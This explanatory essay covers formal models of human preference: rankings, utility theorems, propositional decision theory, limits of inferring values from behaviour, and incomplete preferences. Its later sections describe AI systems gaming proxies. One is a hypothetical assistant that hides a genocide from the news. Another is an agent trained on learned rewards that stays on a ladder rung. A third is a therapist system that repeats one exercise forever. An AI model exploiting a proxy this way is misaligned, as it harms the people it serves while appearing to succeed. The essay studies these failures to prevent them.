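# Formal representations of human preferences and how they combine

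## Preferences as orderings, and what a list of terminal values leaves out

Decision theorists, economists and most philosophers use the word "preference" to mean a comparison in which a person would rather have one thing than another. The things may be small (tea or coffee) or large (a career, a law, the future of a country). Anyone who wants to advise a person, act on her behalf or check whether her choices are consistent needs some record of her preferences.

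The most familiar way to record a person's preferences is to list what she cares about, such as comfort, leisure, friendship and being of use. A terminal value is something she wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something she wants because it leads to something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Decision theorists instead start with a mathematical structure, which at its simplest is a ranking of whole options. A ranking contains information that no list of terminal values does, as the following example of job offers shows.

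### Ranking whole options

Ana has four job offers. She cares about pay, free time and how useful the work is to other people. She rates the usefulness herself, from 0 to 10.

| Job | Pay per year | Free hours per week | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $90,000 | 20 | 3 |
| Clinic | $60,000 | 30 | 8 |
| School | $50,000 | 35 | 8 |
| Council | $55,000 | 30 | 3 |

A ≽ B means that Ana considers A at least as good as B. Her preference relation consists of all such judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. Ana strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

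Suppose Ana begins cautiously, and ranks one job at least as high as another only if it is at least as good in all three respects. She then ranks the clinic above the council, because it offers more pay, equal free time and more useful work. In each of the other five pairs, each job is better than the other in some respect, so she leaves those pairs unranked. Her relation is reflexive, meaning that every job is at least as good as itself, and transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A relation with both properties is a preorder. It is also complete if, for every pair, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Both hold in a tie, whereas neither holds for an unranked pair. Whether a reasonable person must rank every pair is disputed. After some thought, Ana ranks them all, with the clinic and the school tied for first place, the bank next and the council last.

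Preferences among options that differ in several respects can easily violate transitivity. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a Mr. S. who may become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. Yet he prefers assistant to full professor, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the rank. He has a decent reason for each preference, but whichever job he takes, he likes another one better, and Davidson and colleagues consider the pattern irrational for that reason. In their example, the department head exploits it by repeatedly charging Mr. S. $25 to switch to the job he prefers, a scheme philosophers call a money pump.

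Neither argument is conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that the pump works only if it is always worth paying something for the next swap, whatever has gone before. And a person can often choose sensibly when her preferences meet only a condition weaker than full transitivity. Indifference causes a separate difficulty. If each of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the cup before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker may be indifferent at every step and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Davidson and colleagues reply to such cases that a rational person need not be able to detect where the difference lies, but if she holds that the first cup is better than the last, she must accept that some neighbouring pair differs in value.

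### From a ranking to numbers

Counting can turn a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options into numbers. Each job gets the number of jobs it is at least as good as, including itself. On Ana's finished ranking, the council gets 1, the bank 2, and the clinic and the school 4 each. Better jobs get higher numbers and tied jobs get equal ones, which is all an ordinal utility function requires. On her cautious ranking, the same count gives the clinic 2 and the other three jobs 1. That puts the clinic above the bank, although she had not yet compared them. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single utility function cannot leave a pair unranked.

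As ordinal utilities, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 4 represent only an ordering, so −8, 0, 100 and 100 would represent it equally well. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the best option from 5 to 10 leaves the order unchanged but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

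Infinite sets of options need one more condition to guarantee that a utility function exists. Suppose usefulness and pay vary continuously, and a person follows a lexicographic rule: she takes the more useful job and looks at pay only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function fits it. At each level of usefulness, the function would have to give a well-paid job a higher number than a badly paid one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps at different levels of usefulness cannot overlap, so each would have to contain a different fraction. This is impossible because a continuous scale has uncountably many levels and there are only countably many fractions.

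The economist Gérard Debreu supplied the missing condition, continuity, in 1954. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A ≻ B, every option close enough to A is also better than every option close enough to B. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous, because it ranks the better paid of two equally useful jobs higher, but any drop in that job's usefulness, however small, reverses the order. Debreu's theorem is that every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation over bundles of measurable quantities has a continuous utility function. (His proof had a gap, which he later repaired.) The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences are continuous, and the utility is still only ordinal.

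### How preference displaced pleasure

Through most of the nineteenth century, economists took utility to be a quantity of felt pleasure and held that a person preferred X to Y because X would give her more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the turn away from this view to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should limit themselves to judgements of more and less. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen tried to drop utility as a measured quantity altogether. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, but they continued to treat utility as a way of representing a more basic ranking.

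That created a problem for the theory of decisions under uncertainty. Its standard advice is to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If utilities are merely ordinal, this advice doesn't determine which option to choose, as the renumbered averages show. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern presented a simpler one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and their version became the foundation of the modern theory.

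### What gambles add

Their idea is to ask about gambles as well as sure things. We assign the council job utility 0 and the clinic job utility 1, then offer Ana a choice between the bank job for certain and a gamble that yields the clinic job with probability p and the council job otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is near 1 and the bank job when p is near 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.75, she is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so the bank job has utility 0.75.

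The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the council had been set at 20 and the clinic at 60, the bank would have come out at 20 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. It makes no sense to call the bank three quarters as good as the clinic, because on the second scale the ratio is five sixths. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from bank to clinic is a third of the step from council to bank (0.25 against 0.75, or 10 against 30). A scale of this type is called an interval scale, and Celsius and Fahrenheit are everyday examples.

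For the method to work, a person's preferences must meet certain conditions. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the lecture notes *Preference*, gives the modern list:

- Completeness and transitivity hold for gambles as well as for sure outcomes.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
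- Reduction: two gambles that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order she does. Any two such functions u and u′ differ only in zero point and unit, so u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0.

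The conditions are substantive assumptions that people can reject. Continuity rules out an outcome infinitely worse than the rest. Davidson and colleagues give the example of being eaten by a tiger, which some people would not risk at any odds for any sum of money. They also describe a diner who would rather pay for dinner than let his friend pay, but would much rather toss a coin for it than do either. Expected utilities computed from the two outcomes alone cannot represent his preferences, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated this problem. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that a special pleasure in gambling could not be included consistently at that level of the theory. They also had doubts about completeness, and thought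 a theory without it was possible but more complicated.

The numbers summarise how a person ranks gambles, and interpreting them as anything more requires further argument. Schwarz's *Preference* makes it a separate premise that the function recovered from these rankings is her true utility function. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank every option and gamble the same way, but one finds that the options range from living hell to a dream come true, while the other finds them all somewhere between bad and quite bad. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature. People first knew only that one body felt warmer than another. Thermometers then provided a scale on which only the zero and the unit were conventional, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed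 utility at the second stage, where the zero and the unit are still conventional.

### What the list omits

People usually express their preferences in sentences like "I prefer free time to pay", not as a ranking of complete alternatives. Philosophers have studied the structure of preferences with logical tools since the early twentieth century, and Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 published the first complete systems of preference logic, which analyze such sentences directly. These sentences are hard to interpret because the things they compare do not exclude each other. "I prefer a dog to a cat", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. From someone who already has a cat, it may mean that having both animals is better than having only the cat. Sven Ove Hansson makes the choice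 of reading explicit by specifying which pairs of complete alternatives the sentence is about. The sentence is true when the first member of every such pair is at least as good as the second. A short sentence about features thus stands for many comparisons between complete alternatives, and it cannot guide a choice until someone specifies which comparisons it covers.

A list of terminal values is shorter still. Suppose Ana's friend Ben has the same four offers and the same list: material comfort, free time and being useful to others, each valued for its own sake, and nothing else. If pay stands in for material comfort and more of each value is better, the list implies only that the clinic beats the council. Of the 75 possible complete rankings of four jobs, including ties, 31 are consistent with the list.

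Trade-offs are the plainest omission. Ana would give up $2,000 a year for another free hour a week and $3,000 for another point of usefulness. A move from the bank to the clinic costs her $30,000 and brings ten hours and five points, worth $35,000 to her, so she takes the clinic. Ben would pay $1,000 for the hour and $2,000 for the point. The same gains are worth $20,000 to him, and he takes the bank. (To add the gains up like this is already an assumption about how values combine, and it can fail.)

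Identical trade-offs would not guarantee agreement either. Suppose Ben makes the same trade-offs as Ana, but needs $70,000 a year to support his parents, and no amount of free time or usefulness would make up for earning less. He takes the bank job because his other values count only once he earns that much, and the list "comfort, free time, usefulness" leaves out that condition.

Values can also interact. Suppose Ben likes to travel, so an hour off is worth more to him when he has money to spend. After living costs of $40,000, the bank job leaves him $50,000 and the clinic job $20,000. Each job's score is his spare money in thousands multiplied by his free hours, plus 40 for each point of usefulness. The bank scores 50 × 20 + 120 = 1,120 and the clinic 20 × 30 + 320 = 920. An extra free hour adds 50 to the score at the bank but only 20 at the clinic, so no single weight beside "free time"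 on a list of his values could describe his preferences.

However, Ben's ranking of the four jobs also leaves out whether he wants the salary for itself or for the comfort it buys. If rents doubled, he might rank the jobs quite differently, even if what he wants for its own sake stayed the same.

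## Deciding what the preferences are about, and separating ends from means

Ben's ranking of the four jobs could change with the rents because a job is largely a means to other things. The ranking mixes what Ben wants with what he believes each job will bring him, so it becomes outdated when those beliefs do. Anyone who writes down preferences must therefore first decide what the ranking compares. The options include goods, consequences, gambles, statements about the world and whole histories, and each makes some preferences easy to express and others awkward or impossible.

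### Goods, consequences and gambles

Economists commonly compare bundles of goods, written as lists of quantities. Bundles have prices, and an observer can see who buys what. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether a person prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a house, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Some economists have added formulas for what a household produces from its goods, but these are very hard to determine.

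Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, consider the same difficulty for an analyst advising a client. In their example, the client wants to place facilities in a city of 20 districts, where each facility serves the districts next to it. A plan is a string of 20 yes-or-no decisions, so there are 1,048,576 plans. The client has opinions about how many districts a plan covers and how many facilities it opens, but not about most of the plans as strings. They advise the analyst to agree with the client on the set her preferences apply to, and to describe the options in the terms that matter to her, even if the description is incomplete.

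Most consequences are uncertain at the time of choice, which is one reason to compare gambles, or acts with uncertain outcomes. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this the orthodox starting point of decision theory. Gambles also reveal how strong a preference is, which is how the bank job got a value of 0.75 for Ana. But the theory then needs her preferences over lotteries that no employer will ever offer. Some preferences are also about things nobody can choose, such as whether a lottery ticket wins.

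### Statements about the world

Most philosophers take preferences to compare propositions, meaning statements that may be true or false, such as "Ana takes the bank job" or "the clinic closes next year". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker turned this idea into a theory of decision in the 1960s. Its central rule covers two propositions X and Y that cannot both be true. If P is probability and U is utility (Jeffrey's word was desirability), then

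U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose the bank may merge with a rival. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that she takes the job and the merger goes ahead, which would be worth 0.3 to her, and a 30% chance that she takes it and the merger fails, which would be worth 0.9. "Ana takes the bank job" is then worth (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.75. She could split the merger case again, into a merger with layoffs and one without, and so on. Bolker's axioms assume that this splitting never ends, so the theory does not need a complete description of the world.

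The theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which is not always a good guide to action. Suppose people from rich families take badly paid council jobs more often than others do. News that Ana had taken the council job would then make it more likely that she has an inheritance coming, although taking the job would not cause her to inherit. Evidential decision theory counts this higher probability in the job's favour, while causal decision theory counts only what the job would bring about. Bolker's theorem provides a foundation for the evidential theory. Joyce (1999) wrote in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that the causal theory's main foundational weakness had always been the lack of an adequate counterpart to that theorem.

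In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, preferences compare possible worlds, which are complete physical configurations of the universe. A utility function gives each world a number that a computer program could calculate to any accuracy. If someone cares about beauty, her utility function must then detect it from the arrangement of particles. On the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, she can value "the valley stays beautiful" directly, because she can assign value to anything she can think about.

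### When value depends on a whole history

Demski's main example is a button that a person may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history day by day can output 10 once it finds a press. If there is no press, it keeps reading forever, because a press could still come later. So no program can calculate this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

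Estimating the prospects from day to day can be simple all the same. Suppose the person gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to a first press on day 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the start her prospects are worth 0. After one day without a press, the chance that she ever presses is 1/3 and her prospects are worth −3.3. After three days the figures are 1/9 and −7.8. (Such a person would press at once, and Demski does not offer the example as a cure for procrastination.)

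Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, agreed that preferences should not depend on a theory of microscopic physics, but thought that a utility function over large-scale things such as people would avoid this. In her version of the example, someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate the days one at a time, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, so moving from worlds to propositions does not always make the numbers computable. Such preferences may also leave a person with no best plan. If pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worst, each day is better than the one before. Demski replied that people switch between ways of describing the world and can always add another fact to any world they imagine. That is a good reason not to require complete worlds,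 but it does not show that anyone needs an uncomputable utility function.

More ordinary preferences can also concern whole histories. Suppose Ana would rather earn $50,000, then $60,000, then $70,000 than the same salaries in reverse, because she likes to see progress. A ranking of histories can include this preference directly. Most computational work uses a more compact form, the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (They write β for γ.) The value of a course of action is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. With pay in thousands as the reward and γ = 0.9, the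 falling salaries score 164.5 and the rising ones 160.7. The falling salaries also score higher for every other γ below 1. To reproduce Ana's preference, a modeller has to include last year's pay in the description of the current state and reward the increase.

### Things a person cannot observe

Ana gave the clinic 8 out of 10 for usefulness. She cares about whether the patients get better, which she infers from what she sees and hears. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own models of the world, and that this makes it hard even to say what satisfying those values would mean.

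Ana wants the patients to recover, and being tricked into thinking they had would not satisfy her. Her values therefore seem to concern the world, not her estimate of it. This conflicts with another plausible claim, that the things she values are defined inside her model, which may contain things that do not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what anyone could do for her. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and to define "correspond". Wentworth thinks that many variables have counterparts. For example, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could learn something about one tree by examining another.

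The problem matters in practice for an assistant that learns preferences by asking. Suppose it shows a person pictures from different possible worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is under way in a distant country, but she ranks them low only if the pictures include news of it. The assistant may conclude that she minds the news rather than the killing itself, and bring about a world where the killing goes unreported. Asking her to rank the assistant's actions instead would help only if she could foresee their effects. She may lack the time or an accurate enough model of the world, and some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

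Observing Ana's behavior can't replace asking her what she values, because she may care about the happiness of people she will never meet or affect, and none of her choices can show how much. Anyone relying on behavior has to predict the rest of a person's values from a limited sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem and proposes using the structure of human values to make the prediction.

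### Why choices do not reveal ends

A person's choices may not show what she wants for its own sake. Suppose she can either stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a training course that is worth −1 in itself but leads a year later to a job worth 10. With a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking the course is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so she enrols. Another person values the course itself at 8 and the job at 0. He also enrols, and he too prefers the course to staying at home by 8.

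The two reward functions belong to a large family that produces the same behaviour. Adding γ·E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number and E is the expected value. In the example, Φ is 10 for having the job and 0 otherwise, which moves all the reward from the job to the course. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour identifies rewards only up to a change of this type, however much data there is, if the discount factor and the transition probabilities stay fixed. Changing the circumstances can help distinguish the rewards. If the job disappears, she stays at home and he still enrols. Otherwise the researcher has to restrict the form of the reward function or fix Φ by convention.

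That reasoning assumes competent planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption and find an ambiguity that observing the person in more environments may not remove. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her good sense and biases. Even an observer who can predict everything she will do knows only the resulting policy π. A pair (p, R) fits that policy if p(R) = π.

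Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, since a planner may ignore R and output π regardless. Suppose Ana takes the clinic job. All of these pairs fit:

- She wants roughly what she appears to want, and plans fairly well.
- She wants nothing at all, and would have acted the same way whatever she wanted.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
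- She gets −1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants the exact opposite of what she appears to want, and her planning fails her just as reliably as it served her in the first case.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists normally would, does not rule out the later explanations, however contrived they seem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits yields π in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The second, third and fourth explanations add only a few instructions to π, so they are among the simplest. The fifth needs only two more minus signs than the first.

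These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the sensible pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as negation are short to write. They also only conjecture their last step, that the sensible pair is markedly more complex than the silly ones. Their main argument for it is that a sensible pair has to specify a person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include that difference and many others. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite.

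Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with theories in physics. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions for all possible data, an engineer can use either. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions from a helper. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

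### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people could not have learned these "normative assumptions", as they call them, from observation alone. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions to build into a learning system.

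The oldest assumption is that people choose what they prefer, as in Samuelson's definition of preference by choice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation, but object that a person who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the total reward they can expect from that action onwards and σ is the amount of noise. With σ = 1 and two possible actions, the person takes the one with the higher Q 73% of the time if the difference in Q is one, and 95% of the time if it is three.

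Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers use this formula but explain it differently. Economists suppose that the person always takes the best option, partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers derive it by adding a direct reward for varying one's actions. Researchers used such methods to fit a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. They assumed that travellers are fairly good at choosing routes, which is probably true, so their success does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

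Noise is a poor model of mistakes that people repeat. Under a model of noisy rationality, someone who stays up too late every night and regrets it every morning appears to want to stay up. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore estimated preferences jointly with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving the near future disproportionate weight. This works for biases that the researcher has thought to include. A more flexible approach starts with a noisily rational model of the planner and adapts it to the person's systematic errors. Other researchers have tried to explain biases as sensible ways to save mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can do this in practice, and add that it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

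Another option is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens, which only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are opposites. An observer could tell which aim she has if he could see that her decision procedure estimates probabilities from the cards rather than from Bob's manner. But he would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, which is another case of the pointers problem. Armstrong later proposed starting from the partial comparisons people make in their own mental models and combining them into a utility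 function.

### What happens when a learner mistakes means for ends

An assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, it should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts from this case and examines how much harm an assistant does if it partly confuses means and ends.

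Their model has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. After one step at the goal it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

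Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps in the common state on average and one step in each of the others. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible result is −1 per step, which the agent gets by moving to the intermediate state and staying there.

Now suppose the agent maximises a proxy objective that is correct except at the intermediate state, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1. By the proxy, always moving on earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step. This result depends on how long the agent has to wait in the common state, not on the size of M. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M + M/20 by the proxy, while staying earns M/20 per step, so staying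 is better by the proxy whenever 1/ε is more than 19.

An error of this kind arises naturally when a proxy mixes the reward of a state with what the person expects to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues define V\*(s), the value of state s, as the expected sum of all rewards from s onwards under the best policy, after subtracting the best average reward from each. A proxy r̂ conflates reward r and value V\* to degree β if c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*, where c is positive, k is any constant and β is above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because the zero point and unit of a reward function are arbitrary, as they are for utility. With M = 100, ε = 0.01 and the value of the common state set to 0, the figures are:

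| State | Reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The intermediate state has the lowest reward, but its value is almost as high as the goal's because the goal is one step away. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 makes the agent stay in the intermediate state. According to Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the same happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

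Their second theorem shows that a standard method of learning from human choices can produce complete conflation. People compare short segments of behaviour, and the method is based on the assumption that they prefer segments with more total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people add the reward along the way to the value of the state where the segment ends. If two one-step segments start in the same state, the reward of that state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The method treats the choice as evidence about the rewards of those states. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β = 1. In the example, the learned reward is 97.1 higher for the intermediate state than for the common state, and the agent stays in the intermediate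 state. Once conflation is complete, M no longer has to be large; with ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

With longer segments the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures in that case too. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. First, high-reward states are hard to visit often. Second, the agent can frequently visit some states that have high value but well-below-average reward. They say their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

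In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. When Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a thought experiment, Marklund and colleagues describe an automated therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that earns reward for each short success, and nothing more once the patient is cured and leaves, would earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

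Rewarding progress can be harmless. The terms in Φ in the training example also credit a person for getting closer to what she wants, but they subtract the credit when she leaves the state. An agent that stays put gains nothing from them, whereas a conflated proxy rewards it again at every step. The optimal advantage function is similarly safe. It scores an action by how far the action falls short of the best one in the same state, so in the three-state example moving on from the intermediate state scores 0 and staying scores −1.97. A standard learner recovers this function if people judge segments by how far each action falls short of the best one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to make people's answers fit the learner's assumed model, including training people, showing them the quantities in the model and rewording the question. However,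 Bradley Knox and colleagues found that agents performed poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

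## Deciding whether every pair of options must be ranked

A single utility function ranks every pair of options, but Ana's first, cautious ranking of the four jobs left five of the six pairs unranked. Someone recording her preferences at that stage could press her for the missing comparisons or choose a representation that allows unranked pairs.

Requiring every pair of options to be ranked often makes no difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who knows which of five objects she likes best need not rank the other four. The requirement matters when the leading options are unranked. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) criticise orthodox decision theory for offering no guidance in such cases. The theory treats people with incomplete preferences as irrational, although such preferences are very common in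 ordinary life.

A person can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares a person to a calculator, which has a method for working out any sum entered without having stored them all. The dispute is about whether a reasonable person's method may sometimes produce no ranking.

### Telling a tie from a gap

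A person who sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X may be indifferent between them, or she may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes the two by whether a small improvement to one option settles her choice. If she is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in either pot settles it. If she has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle it.

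The reasoning behind the test is called the small-improvement argument. Let E be the egg, E⁺ the egg with a dollar added, and W the album. If E and W were tied (E ∼ W), then since E⁺ ≻ E, transitivity would imply E⁺ ≻ W. She does not prefer E⁺ to W, so E and W are not tied. She also prefers neither E nor W to the other, so the pair is unranked.

The argument relies on transitivity, which the example of the sugared coffee puts in doubt. Someone could insist that the album's owner is indifferent in the same loose sense as the coffee drinker. Gustafsson thinks it matters little whether this is called indifference or a gap, because indifference that persists after small improvements exposes a person to the same exploitation as a gap does.

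A system that learns from choices can easily mistake options a person cannot compare for options she values equally. Developers of language models often show a person two answers and make her pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Under a model of noisy rationality, an even split between the egg and the album implies that they have equal utility. If the split stays even when the egg comes with a dollar, the model has to give the egg the same utility with and without the dollar, which is wrong.

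### What a gap might be

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Ana may not have worked out how much free time matters to her, and further thought would uncover an answer that already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a gap uniquely resolvable because there is only one correct way to fill it.

Another explanation is vagueness. "Better job" may have borderline cases, as "tall" does. Several ways of making the phrase precise would then fit Ana's judgements equally well, and no hidden fact would make one of them the correct one.

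Gaps may also be impossible to fill because a person cannot weigh the options' advantages against each other. On this view, the options are incomparable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda die out.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some of these cases involve a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Her best-known argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It starts with a talentless sculptor, who was clearly less creative than Mozart, and continues through a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and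 Michelangelo must be comparable. A slightly better Mozart would still not clearly beat Michelangelo, so the two are not equal. The weak point is the claim about small improvements. Similar reasoning would prove that nobody ever becomes tall by growing a millimetre at a time, so anyone who explains gaps in rankings by vagueness can reject the claim.

### Several utility functions in place of one

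Robert Aumann developed the first systematic theory of expected utility without completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for ideally rational people. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. She need not have an exact probability at which she switches. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method requires one, such as the 0.75 at which Ana was indifferent between the bank job and a gamble.

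Aumann kept a single utility function but required only that better options get higher numbers, so an option with a higher number is not necessarily better. The count that put the clinic above the bank on Ana's cautious ranking was a function of this kind. Nobody can recover her ranking from such a function, because it does not show which comparisons she made.

A set of functions solves this problem. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, define a multi-representation of a preorder as a non-empty set U of functions such that

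x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that don't rank every pair of options. If the functions disagree about a pair, the pair is unranked. This approach is credited to Efe Ok in 2002, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok applied it to gambles in 2004.

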